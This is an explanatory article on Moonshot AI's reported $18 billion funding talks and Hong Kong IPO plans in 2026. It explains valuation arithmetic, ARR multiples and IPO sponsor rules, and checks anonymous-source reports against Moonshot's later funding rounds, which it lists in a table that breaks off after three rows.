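# Moonshot AI's $18 billion funding talks and Hong Kong listing plan of March 2026

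## Moonshot AI and how a private company gets a valuation

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. It earns money from its chatbot, Kimi, and from software developers who pay to use its models. In mid-March 2026 it was trying to raise as much as $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation*. Its valuation three months earlier had been less than a quarter of that. The company had also begun to consider going public in Hong Kong.

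Moonshot's shares don't trade on an exchange, and the company doesn't publish accounts. The company and a few investors negotiate a valuation like $18 billion, and outsiders hear of it mostly from people close to the talks. By November 2026 Moonshot had not yet listed, but it was reorganising its ownership to prepare for a listing, according to *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

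### From long documents to open models

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, whom he knew from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025) lists a fourth founder, Zhang Yutao, also from Tsinghua. Yang, then 30, had finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years, worked at Google and Meta, and led the work on XLNet, a method of training language models that other researchers have cited more than 10,000 times. Investors in a company without a product have little to judge except the people, and Yang's record was unusually strong.

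He had also run a company before, Recurrent AI, which made AI sales tools for businesses and raised nearly $100 million. When Yang and Zhang left it to start Moonshot, five of its investors took the matter to arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that the pair had begun raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the waivers they needed. MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin* mentions a settlement, but Caixin's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI*, published in September 2026, reports that negotiations over equity were still going on.

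Kimi, named after Yang's English name, came out in October 2023. It attracted users because it could take in a lot of text at once. The limit was 200,000 Chinese characters at first and 2 million, the length of several novels, by March 2024. People used it to get through long reports and search the web, and by November 2024 Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users.

Moonshot had many competitors. Two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their accounts and share prices are public. Zhipu is a Beijing developer that Yang's former Tsinghua supervisor, Tang Jie, co-founded, and MiniMax is a Shanghai developer of language models and video tools. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer known for cheap and capable models, stayed private, and it took no outside money until May 2026, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising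 meeting*.

DeepSeek did the most damage to Kimi when it released R1, a low-cost model that anyone could download, in January 2025 and drew the public's attention. Kimi fell from third among Chinese AI apps by monthly users in August 2024 to seventh in June 2025, according to figures from aicpb.com, a Chinese website that tracks AI products, cited in InnovationAus' *China’s Moonshot AI releases new open-source model*. DeepSeek was probably not the only cause, since Kimi had also suffered outages and lost ground to apps from much larger companies.

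Moonshot then cut its advertising, abandoned its K1 model and put its resources into a bigger one, K2, according to Caixin. K2 came out in July 2025 with 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and uses 32 billion of them at a time, according to CGTN's *China's Moonshot AI launches 1T-parameter model, open-sourced at release* (2025). Kimi's earlier models had been closed, but K2 was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Moonshot recovered partly with the help of DeepSeek, the rival that had set it back. Moonshot's engineers told The Wire China that K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's model.

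K2.5 followed in January 2026. It could work with images and video as well as text, and could split a large task among as many as 100 copies of itself. Moonshot was offering this model during the $18 billion funding talks. Because its weights were free to download, a customer with enough hardware could run it without paying Moonshot. The company's income had to come from people who chose to subscribe to Kimi or rent the model on Moonshot's servers.

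Moonshot's main backers include some of China's largest internet companies. Fortune (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, the food-delivery company Meituan, and HSG, the venture capital firm formerly called Sequoia China. The investment firm IDG Capital led the round that closed at the end of 2025. Alibaba made the largest early investment. Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) puts its stake at about 36%, bought for about $0.8 billion. Unlike most figures about Moonshot, these come from a listed company's filing.

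### What $1 billion at $18 billion means

A company that raises money this way creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. Multiply that price by the number of all the company's shares and the result is its valuation. The pre-money valuation is the value before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is the value afterwards. Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations*, a guide from a company that makes software for start-ups, gives the relation:

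Post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new investment

Suppose that Moonshot has 180 million shares (an invented number that doesn't affect the result) and that $18 billion is the pre-money valuation. Each share then costs $100. The new investors' $1 billion buys 10 million new shares, which brings the total to 190 million. The company is now worth $19 billion, which is the earlier $18 billion plus the $1 billion in new cash. The new investors own 10 million of the 190 million shares, or 5.3%.

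If $18 billion is instead the post-money valuation, the old shares are together worth only $17 billion, or about $94 each. The same $1 billion buys about 10.6 million shares, and the new investors own 5.6% of the company.

The difference matters more to existing shareholders than one would guess from those percentages. Someone who owned a tenth of Moonshot before the round would hold a stake worth $1.8 billion in the first case and $1.7 billion in the second. Either way, the new shares would reduce that person's stake slightly, to about 9.5% or 9.4% of the company, which investors call dilution.

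Bloomberg's wording in March, that the round "would value the start-up at about US$18 billion", could refer to the company's value before or after the investment. Its June description of a later round was clearer, valuing Moonshot at $20 billion "after the investment", in Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). The ambiguity matters little for the March figure, since $1 billion is small next to $18 billion, but it matters much more when a company sells a large part of itself. Raising $1 billion at $2.5 billion, roughly the terms of Moonshot's round in February 2024, would give investors 29% of the company if the valuation excluded the new money and 40% if it included it.

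In March 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion from investors for about a twentieth of the company. The $18 billion valuation applies the price of that stake to the whole company, which nobody was offering to buy for that amount. Investors who thought the price was too high could decline to invest, but the valuation would not reflect their doubts. On a stock exchange, they could lower the price by selling shares or betting against them.

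Another problem is that the new shares are often worth more than the old ones, because venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the value of these protections in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. Their main example is the American payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave a post-money valuation of $6 billion, which the financial press reported as the company's value. But the buyers had also been promised at least $18.56 a share if Square went public. Square went public a year later at $9 a share, and these investors received extra shares to make up the difference, at the other shareholders' expense. After accounting for that promise and the other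 protections, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that Square was worth $2.2 billion at the time of the 2014 round.

"Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality" found that the reported valuations of 135 American companies, each above $1 billion, were on average 48% higher than its estimates of their fair value. A company's reported valuation can also rise when its fair value falls. In August 2008, after failed launches and during a financial crisis, SpaceX raised its reported valuation by 36% by promising the new investors twice their money back. The paper estimated that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

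How far this applies to Moonshot is hard to judge because the terms of its shares are not public. Alibaba's filing describes its stake as preferred stock, so Moonshot has more than one class of share. Companies tend to give investors generous protections when money is hard to find, but Moonshot could raise money easily at the start of 2026. Yang told staff that the latest round had drawn far more money than the company wanted, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). A correction as large as Square's therefore seems unlikely, but some correction is probably due because Gornall and Strebulaev found an overstatement at all 135 companies they studied.

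### Revenue, ARR and multiples

When a company has no profit, investors judge whether its price is high by comparing the price with its revenue. The revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by yearly revenue, lets them compare companies of different sizes.

Young companies often use annual recurring revenue (ARR) instead of yearly revenue. PYMNTS's *AI Firms’ Annual Recurring Revenue Metrics Draw Scrutiny* describes the usual calculation, which multiplies one month's revenue from recurring contracts by 12. ARR is a rate, so for a fast-growing company it can be far higher than the past year's revenue. If monthly revenue climbs steadily from $5 million in January to $15 million in December, the year's revenue is $120 million, but ARR in December is $180 million. A company valued at $1.8 billion would then be priced at 15 times its revenue or 10 times its ARR, and its founders will naturally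 quote the ARR multiple because it makes the price look lower.

If growth continues, ARR is the better guide to the coming year, but it can mislead when revenue counted as recurring does not recur. ARR became popular with companies that sold software by annual subscription, where a customer in March was almost certainly still a customer in October. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*, that AI founders were also counting short trials, one-off deals and contracts that had not yet started. ARR does not have to be audited, and no regulator defines it.

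Moonshot sells much of its service by the token, a unit of text a few letters long. Developers who pay by the token can switch to another model within a week. Calculating annual recurring revenue (ARR) by multiplying a busy month's revenue by 12 therefore assumes a level of spending that customers haven't committed to. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March 2026, which would make $18 billion nearly 180 times ARR.

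### Why Moonshot keeps raising money, and what a listing would add

An ordinary software company that runs short of money can pause development and rely for a while on sales of its existing products. A developer of large models can't do this for long, because its product goes out of date in months. Kimi fell from third place to seventh in less than a year. Each new model needs a long, expensive training run on thousands of specialised chips before it earns anything, and these runs tend to grow. K2 had 1 trillion parameters, and its successor K3, released in July 2026, had 2.8 trillion. More users also raise costs, since every answer uses computing power and many of Kimi's users pay nothing.

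Moonshot planned to spend the money from its round at the end of 2025 on computing capacity and K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C*. At the time, it held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash. Even so, it closed three more rounds in January and February 2026, totaling $1.9 billion by CnTechPost's count, and by March it was seeking up to $1 billion more.

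The company's need for money explains part of this, and its higher valuation explains some of the rest. An investment of $1 billion would have bought roughly a fifth of the company at December's $4.3 billion valuation, but only about a twentieth at $18 billion. A founder who expects to need the money eventually has good reason to raise it while that means giving up so little of the company, particularly if rivals are doing the same.

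An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, together with a listing on an exchange. Like a private round, it raises cash, and it makes it easier for the company to sell more shares later. It also gives investors, founders and employees a way to sell their shares, according to Renaissance Capital's *Initial Public Offering (IPO)*. For early backers, this is the most important benefit. An investor who bought into Moonshot in 2023 had an enormous paper gain by March 2026 but no market in which to sell, and venture funds must eventually return money to their own investors. In exchange, the company has to publish audited accounts and accept a share price that public investors set every trading day.

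At the start of 2026 Yang did not think a listing was worth the public disclosure it required. He told staff in a letter of 31 December that Moonshot was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term", though he did not rule one out, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). Moonshot had just raised $500 million without opening its books to the public, and Zhipu and MiniMax each hoped to raise only a little more than that in their upcoming listings.

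## What unnamed sources said in March 2026

Less than three months after Yang's letter, Bloomberg reported twice within two weeks that Moonshot was moving much faster than he had suggested. Neither story named its sources, and Moonshot did not confirm either. Most of what the public knew that month about the $18 billion valuation and the listing plan came from these two stories and a third in the Wall Street Journal.

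### The reports of 14 and 26 March

Bloomberg reported the $18 billion talks on Saturday 14 March, citing people familiar with the matter who wanted anonymity because the information was private. They also said Moonshot had raised more than $700 million earlier in 2026 at a $10 billion valuation, and $500 million towards the end of 2025, as one instalment of a larger fundraising, at a $4.3 billion valuation. A Moonshot spokesperson didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

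On 17 February, China Star Market, a Chinese financial news outlet, put the target valuation for Moonshot's next round at $10 billion to $12 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot valuation set to quadruple to $18 billion* (2026). Less than four weeks later the target was $18 billion, at least 50% higher.

One of Bloomberg's sources pointed to Moonshot's sales as a reason. This person said monthly sales had exceeded the company's revenue for the whole of 2025 after the recent launch of Kimi Claw, its version of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf and had become a craze in China. The sales claim came from one person, while Bloomberg attributed the valuations to several.

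The second story appeared on 26 March. China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026), an agency version of the story, reports that Moonshot was "in the early stages of considering" an offering in Hong Kong. Unnamed sources said the company had talked with China International Capital Corp (CICC), a large Chinese investment bank, and Goldman Sachs about working on the offering. They also said that the timing was uncertain and that there might be no IPO. Moonshot and Goldman declined to comment, and CICC didn't respond.

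The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Moonshot might replace its Cayman Islands holding company with one in mainland China or Hong Kong to prepare for a listing, according to a summary on the AI news site Ben's Bites. The Journal also gave a valuation of about $18 billion. The figure is more credible because two news organisations reported it, but their reporters may have spoken to the same people.

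The Journal's March report that Moonshot might dismantle its offshore structure held up well. In April, three people told Reuters that the company had not yet decided what to do about the structure, according to Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026). In May, Moonshot emailed its shareholders that it would begin dismantling it, as Bloomberg's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported.

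### What talks with a bank amount to

"Held talks" describes the earliest stage of a company's dealings with the banks that could take it public, and a company can talk to several banks without hiring any. The talks usually begin with a pitch, in which bankers present their view of what the company might be worth, when it should list and which investors would buy. The bankers pitch without pay in the hope of being hired, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about the price.

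If the company goes ahead, it signs a mandate letter with one or more banks, setting out their roles and fees. Bankers, lawyers and accountants then start work on the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors. From this point the company is spending substantial money and management time, although it can still stop.

Hong Kong's stock exchange also requires every new applicant for a listing to appoint at least one sponsor. A sponsor is a firm, normally an investment bank, that is licensed by the city's Securities and Futures Commission and takes responsibility for checking the company. At least one sponsor must be independent of the applicant. The sponsor's staff examine the accounts and contracts, interview customers and suppliers, and question the directors. They also help write the prospectus and answer regulators' questions. The sponsor must finish most of its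 checks before the company applies, and must be formally appointed at least two months before the application.

Sponsors risk heavy penalties if they do this work badly. In 2019 the Securities and Futures Commission fined UBS HK$375 million and barred one of its units from sponsoring listings for a year because of failures in earlier IPOs. Appointing a sponsor is therefore much stronger evidence of a company's plans than meeting with a bank, because the sponsor has accepted a legal risk and the required waiting period before the company can apply to list has begun.

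The March report put Moonshot at the first of these stages. Bloomberg had used firmer language about its rivals the year before. In June, *Alibaba-Backed ‘AI Dragon’ MiniMax Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025) said MiniMax "has hired financial advisers", and in July, *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) said Zhipu was already "working with" advisers. Both companies listed about six or seven months later. Moonshot in March 2026 was probably further from a listing than either company had been when those reports appeared.

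Retellings quickly lost the distinction between contacting banks and hiring them. The Chinese headline of BroadChain's *Kimi's parent company Moonshot AI considers Hong Kong IPO* (2026) used a verb meaning "approach" or "contact", but the site's automatic translation turned it into "has engaged", which an English reader would take to mean that Moonshot had hired the banks.

### What had changed since the "no rush" letter

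Yang's letter was leaked, and the Chinese outlet LatePost reported on it the day he wrote it. Moonshot declined to comment. Accounts differ on who said there was "no rush". South China Morning Post attributed the line to the letter, while The Decoder attributed the lack of hurry to an insider, who cited the company's cash reserves. TechNode (2025) also credited unnamed sources. The sentiment was probably Yang's either way, but these reports are weaker evidence than a public statement by the company would have been.

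The report of talks with banks came 85 days after Yang's letter. When he wrote it, neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had listed yet, and nobody knew what public investors would pay for a Chinese developer of large language models. By 26 March each was worth roughly $40 billion, more than twice the valuation Moonshot was seeking. Hong Kong IPOs as a whole raised almost $14 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to Gordon (2026), Fortune's Asia editor. Yang had thought a listing wasn't worth the disclosure, but it could now raise much more money.

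If Bloomberg's single source on Kimi Claw was right, Moonshot's sales were also growing fast, and would look better in a prospectus than the figures it would have had to show in December. But Chinese regulators had made listing harder. In March they said they had told some companies with offshore holding structures to dismantle them, which costs money and can delay a listing by months. Because the regulators' pressure discouraged listing, the most likely explanation for the change in Moonshot's plans is the share prices of its listed rivals.

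The reversal was also smaller than it looks. In December, Yang had ruled out only a hurried listing in the short term. A company that starts talking to banks in March can hardly list before the autumn, because the mandate, the sponsor's checks and the regulators' review all take time. Meeting Goldman Sachs in March would therefore be consistent with what Yang said in December.

### Who gains from a leaked price

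Nearly everyone who knows about a private funding round has money at stake in it. The company is selling shares, and a published figure of $18 billion gives buyers a starting point for negotiation. News that the price has quadrupled may also persuade a hesitant fund that it will pay even more if it waits. Earlier investors benefit too. IDG Capital put $150 million into the round at $4.3 billion, and at $18 billion those shares would be worth a little over $600 million before dilution. A fund can point to a gain like that when it asks its own investors for more money. This gives an investor in IDG's position a reason to speak to a reporter, though it isn't evidence that IDG did.

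Advisers have their own reason to disclose a famous deal, because they want other founders to know they closed it. Jiang reports in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* that HF Capital, the financial adviser on Moonshot's next completed round, posted that round's valuation and terms on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and later deleted the post.

Leaks about listings can move share prices. Baidu's shares rose by as much as 7.8% in Hong Kong around the time of Bloomberg's *Baidu Is Said to Weigh Hong Kong IPO for AI Chip Unit* (2025), which also relied on unnamed people and described early deliberations. Moonshot's shares were not publicly traded, so the sources had less reason to leak for that purpose. But the story of 26 March helped the funding round, whether or not anyone planned it that way. Moonshot was still trying to sell shares at a valuation of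 $18 billion, and such shares are easier to sell when buyers expect to be able to resell them on an exchange within a year or so.

Some people would rather leak a low number, such as a fund that wants to invest at a lower valuation and gains if others believe demand is weak. Kling AI, the video-generation business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, first talked to investors about a $20 billion valuation, then lowered its target to match their appetite, according to Bloomberg's *General Atlantic in Talks to Lead Round for China’s Kling AI* (2026). In June 2026 it was seeking more than $2 billion at a valuation of $18 billion after the investment. Moonshot's $18 billion was also an asking price at the start of talks and could have fallen, although its next round to close was at $20 billion.

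Figures from sources with these motives can still be accurate. A source who invents a price can embarrass the reporter within weeks, when the deal closes, and lose a useful contact. Self-interested sources are more likely to release information when it benefits them and leave out what doesn't help them.

### What the reports left out

Bloomberg said it did not know who was taking part in the round. Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital had all invested more at a $10 billion valuation, but that doesn't mean they were willing to invest at $18 billion. A new investor would have been better evidence that the price was fair than an existing backer, because a high price raises the paper value of the shares existing backers already own.

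Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had "kicked off discussions", which could mean anything from a first phone call to a draft contract. It did not report that anyone had committed money. The amount, "as much as" $1 billion, was a ceiling, so a round that raised $300 million at $18 billion would also have fitted the report, though it would have shown much less demand.

Bloomberg did not specify in March whether the $18 billion valuation included the new investment. LatePost's December figure of $4.3 billion did include it, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *Dark Side of the Moon Lands $500M Series C Led by IDG*, whose title translates Moonshot's Chinese name literally. Some later accounts of the March talks added the missing detail themselves. The news site gentic.news, for example, gave the valuation as "$18 billion pre-money", a term Bloomberg had not used, which made the figure seem more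 precise than it was.

The funding round that valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion was complete by 31 December 2025, when LatePost and TechNode reported it. The Chinese corporate database Qichacha also dates that valuation to December, according to Reuters' reporting in Invezz. Many accounts misdate it to January 2026, perhaps because newspapers were still reprinting the story in the first week of that month.

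Moonshot seems to have been valued at about $4.8 billion in January, according to *Moonshot AI Achieves $4.8 Billion Valuation Amid Growing Investor Interest* (Miller, 2026). The article is a short item on a website for retail investors and not a strong source, but its figure fits the sequence of valuations. An $18 billion valuation is 4.2 times December's $4.3 billion, which matches Bloomberg's "more than quadrupling", but only 3.75 times January's $4.8 billion.

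### How well such reports hold up

Bloomberg's stories about MiniMax and Zhipu are one way to check how reliable this kind of reporting is. Both said that the company was considering Hong Kong, and both companies did list there. The sources were less accurate about timing and size. MiniMax's thought it could list in 2025. Zhipu's expected an offering of about $300 million, but by the end of the year the company was planning to raise HK$4.35 billion, or about $560 million. The two cases also overstate how reliable such reports are, because people remember reports that came true more easily than those about companies that considered an IPO and dropped the idea.

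On 3 August 2026, International Financing Review (IFR), a trade publication that covers share and bond sales, reported that Moonshot could apply to list in Hong Kong as early as that month and might raise about $3 billion. The same day, a person familiar with the matter told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that this was untrue. The newspaper's reporter also asked Moonshot but got no reply (Li, 2026, *月之暗面最早于本月提交香港IPO申请*).

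Other outlets soon disagreed about who had issued the denial. In *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), TechNode stressed that it came from a source, not from Moonshot. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard wrote that the company had called the report inaccurate. It ran the same text under two contradictory headlines, *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August* and *Moonshot AI plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August IFR reports*. By September, TechNode was also attributing the denial to the company. Moonshot may have spoken to The Standard separately, but National Business Daily gave the most specific account of who answered and who did not. In that account, the denial came from an unnamed source, as the original claim had.

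Corporate registration records provide better evidence of the listing plan than unnamed sources. Records cited in KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* show that Moonshot's mainland company became a joint stock company on 29 July, a legal form it needed before it could sell shares to the public. The article, adapted from a Chinese site that covers IPOs, says the company planned to file its listing application by 30 September.

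The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* says LatePost reported on Wednesday 2 September that Moonshot had applied confidentially. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) says Moonshot applied that week, which began on Monday 31 August. IFR's "as early as August" may therefore have been right, and was wrong by a few days at most.

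The insider's denial could still have been accurate in a narrow sense, if the plan on 3 August was to apply in early September or if the $3 billion figure was wrong. The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* reports that IFR repeated that figure in September, while The Next Web's *Export controls went after China’s chips* reports that Bloomberg soon afterwards gave a figure of up to $5 billion. But anyone who took "untrue" to mean that no application was near would have been badly misled. If Moonshot applied around the start of September, the rule on sponsors required it to have formally appointed one by about the start of July, so a bank had been preparing the application for a month or more when the insider spoke.

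The press was slow to notice that appointment. After Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* still described CICC and Goldman Sachs as "in talks to work on the offering", almost the same wording as in March. That description was out of date unless another bank was already the sponsor. By early September both banks were indeed working on the listing, along with Deutsche Bank and Bank of America.

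Reports of the September application also rely on unnamed sources. Moonshot said it had no comment and no information to disclose, and the exchange does not publish confidential applications. But LatePost, IFR and Bloomberg all reported the application within days of one another, and they described a step the company had already taken. The evidence for it is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for the early talks with two banks reported in March.

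## Prices paid in Moonshot's funding rounds, 2023 to 2026

Completed funding rounds are better evidence of a company's valuation than funding talks, because investors have actually paid. Moonshot completed at least seven rounds between its founding in 2023 and July 2026. Its valuation took more than two years to rise from $300 million to $4.3 billion, and then about seven months to reach $35 billion. Investors probably invested at the $18 billion valuation Moonshot sought in March 2026, although accounts disagree about when.

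### From $300 million to $4.3 billion

Moonshot's first investors put in $60 million at a valuation of $300 million, when the company had 40 employees. In February 2024 Alibaba led a $1 billion round at a valuation of $2.5 billion. This was almost certainly a post-money valuation, meaning that it included the new investment. Alibaba paid about $0.8 billion for about 36% of Moonshot, which implies that the whole company was worth about $2.2 billion. If the $2.5 billion had excluded the new money, Moonshot would have been worth $3.5 billion after the round, and $0.8 billion would have bought only 23%.

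Tencent and the venture firm Gaorong Capital joined a $300 million round in August 2024 that valued Moonshot at $3.3 billion. This valuation, too, seems to include the new cash, since Osawa and Liu, in *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China’s OpenAI*, had reported talks at $3 billion "before the investment". The $4.3 billion valuation that LatePost reported in December 2025 for the year-end round also seems to include it, since press reports that October gave a pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion and Moonshot raised $500 million.

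Dividing a round's pre-money valuation by the previous round's post-money valuation excludes the new cash and gives the change in share price, provided the company issued no other shares in between. From August 2024 to late 2025, Moonshot's valuation rose 30%, from $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion. Its share price rose only 15%, as the value of the existing shares went from $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion. Investors had become only slightly more optimistic in more than a year, during which Kimi lost much of its popularity.

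### How much Moonshot raised in early 2026

Bloomberg reported in March that Moonshot had raised more than $700 million at a $10 billion valuation. TechNode (2026), citing LatePost, gives a total of $1.9 billion from three rounds in January and February. The two figures are compatible if Bloomberg described only one of the three rounds. *报道：月之暗面启动新一轮融资、剑指300亿美元估值，半年估值翻七倍*, a June article by Long Yue on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, splits the $1.9 billion into $500 million, $700 million and $700 million.

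The $500 million round is harder to identify. It may be the round from the end of 2025 counted twice, since the two are the same size and many outlets misdated the 2025 round to January. LatePost's total for the half-year to May, which CnTechPost gives as just over $3.9 billion, is another reason to suspect double counting. That is about the sum of the $1.9 billion and the $2 billion May round, without the $500 million from December.

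But selling another $500 million of shares at December's price would have given Moonshot exactly the $4.8 billion valuation that Miller reported in January. LatePost had also broken the news of the December round, so it was unlikely to count that round twice by mistake. A second $500 million round is therefore somewhat more likely than a double count. If there was no second round, Moonshot raised $1.4 billion in January and February.

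The valuation in the second $700 million round is also uncertain. Long Yue writes that the valuation rose from $10 billion to about $18 billion over the three rounds, which would mean that some investors had paid the higher price by the end of February. That is hard to believe, because the reported target on 17 February was still $10 billion to $12 billion, and in mid-March Bloomberg described talks at $18 billion as having just begun.

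DoNews' *半年估值暴涨近7倍，月之暗面再启20亿美元融资* (2026) gives a date in March, which would fit better. But DoNews is careless with its figures. It says rounds completed in the first half of 2026 raised nearly $6 billion, which adds up only if it includes $2 billion that Moonshot had just started to seek.

Part of the confusion probably arises because people count rounds differently. Investors label a company's main rounds with letters. Moonshot's late 2025 round was Series C and its July 2026 round was Series F, which leaves only D and E for the four fundraisings that LatePost and others list in between. Some of these were probably instalments of the same round. In June, Bloomberg Law called Moonshot's new fundraising its third in six months, while LatePost's list would make it at least the fifth.

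### What became of the $18 billion proposal

In early May Moonshot agreed to a round of about $2 billion. Long-Z, Meituan's investment arm, led it and put in more than $200 million, according to CnTechPost. Song's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion* lists the other investors as Tsing Ventures, the state-owned phone company China Mobile, and CPE, a Chinese private equity firm.

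The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) describes the valuation as post-money and above $20 billion, and Bloomberg in June put it at $20 billion after the investment. Subtracting the $2 billion of new cash leaves a pre-money valuation of about $18 billion. Moonshot therefore most likely got the price it had asked for in March and sold about twice as many shares as it had planned.

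No outlet reported that the March talks led to the May round, so the connection is an inference. iFeng Tech's *月之暗面Kimi启动Pre-IPO融资，估值达500亿美元*, published on 5 August 2026, supports it indirectly. It reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from $18 billion to $50 billion in about three months, which places the $18 billion valuation in early May. Bloomberg's story on the May round, republished by The Edge Singapore as *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round*, describes the earlier proposal as money Moonshot had "sought".

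If Long Yue is right instead, some investors had already bought shares at a valuation of about $18 billion before May, and the Meituan group then paid roughly the same share price. Either way, investors had paid the March price within two months of Bloomberg's report. Moonshot's ARR doubled between early March and April, so the May investors paid far less per dollar of ARR than the March price had implied.

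LatePost and HF Capital, which had advised some of the investors, made the terms public. HF Capital gave the amount, the valuation and an ARR of more than $200 million for April in a WeChat post that later disappeared. Song attributes the announcement to "China Peakedness", probably a literal translation of HF Capital's Chinese name.

Many English-language reports relied solely on the adviser's post. TechCrunch based its story on it, and SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) was based on TechCrunch's story. The post was later deleted, possibly because a client objected to the publicity, so the deletion does not show that the figures were wrong. Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg, but a Long-Z representative confirmed that Long-Z had taken part, which makes the May round one of the better documented.

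Jiang writes that Moonshot completed the round in May, while Bloomberg reported on 8 June that it was "on the verge of closing". These can both be true in a sense, because investors first sign a contract and then transfer the money at the closing, which can be weeks later, and journalists often treat the signing as the end of the round. Moonshot had already begun looking for its next investors before the May investors' money had fully arrived.

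### The rounds at $35 billion and $50 billion

In June Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, which TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) describes as pre-money. It raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, Bloomberg reported on 29 July. ChinaTechNews republished the story as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), which gives the valuation in Singapore dollars in its headline.

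Other figures for the same round are mostly consistent. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) puts the valuation at about $31.5 billion before new capital, or $35 billion with the $3.5 billion added. The closing date is less clear. *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said on 22 July that the round had closed at $30 billion, but a day later Gordon (2026) described Moonshot as still close to finalising it. Jiang's source may have meant that Moonshot had agreed terms with its main investors.

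The figures for this round are probably right, since Bloomberg and the Chinese news outlet The Paper agree on them, but Moonshot's reported confirmation is doubtful. The Paper said it had confirmed the amount and valuation with the company, in the version of its report carried by Eastmoney, *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* (2026). Wallstreetcn's version, published about an hour later under the same title, said only that The Paper's reporter had "learned" of the round, and no longer cited Moonshot as the source. Bloomberg got no answer from the company that day.

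Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, while it was still raising this money. The release seems to have affected the amount raised more than the price, which ended only 5% above the $30 billion that Moonshot had wanted in June. But by 29 July Moonshot was offering shares in its next round at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, 43% more than investors had paid in the round it had just finished.

Moonshot presented this as the last private round before its listing, and at first investors seemed to be in a hurry. A person at an investment institution told The Paper that the round might close the following week. On 5 August iFeng Tech reported that investors had to pay by 15 August, and that only institutions managing at least $500 million could become direct shareholders. KrASIA then gave 27 August as the final closing date.

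That date passed as well. On 3 September China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) still called the round "ongoing". On 6 October Eastmoney's *月之暗面据悉即将完成IPO前融资 估值将达500亿美元* (2026) reported that Moonshot was about to complete it. A day later Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) treated the valuation as achieved, but did not give the amount raised or name an investor.

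The round was supposed to close in early August but had not closed two months later, so it is weaker evidence of a price than the July round. The delay does not show that demand was weak, because Moonshot was changing its corporate structure at the time, and that alone could hold up an investment. The amount is also uncertain, since iFeng Tech's estimate of nearly $6 billion assumes that Moonshot would sell about 10% of itself, as companies commonly do in one round.

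The table lists the rounds and the March proposal. "Completed" means credible reports agree that investors bought shares, and "only reported" means the evidence for a separate round or its price is weak.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead or known investors | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 million | $300 million, basis unclear | Not known | Completed | Later company profiles |
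| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion, almost certainly post-money | Alibaba (lead) | Completed | Alibaba's annual report for its stake; press reports for the valuation |
| August 2024 | $300 million | $3 billion pre-money, $3.3 billion post-money | Tencent, Gaorong Capital | Completed | Osawa and Liu for the pre-money figure; press reports for the rest |
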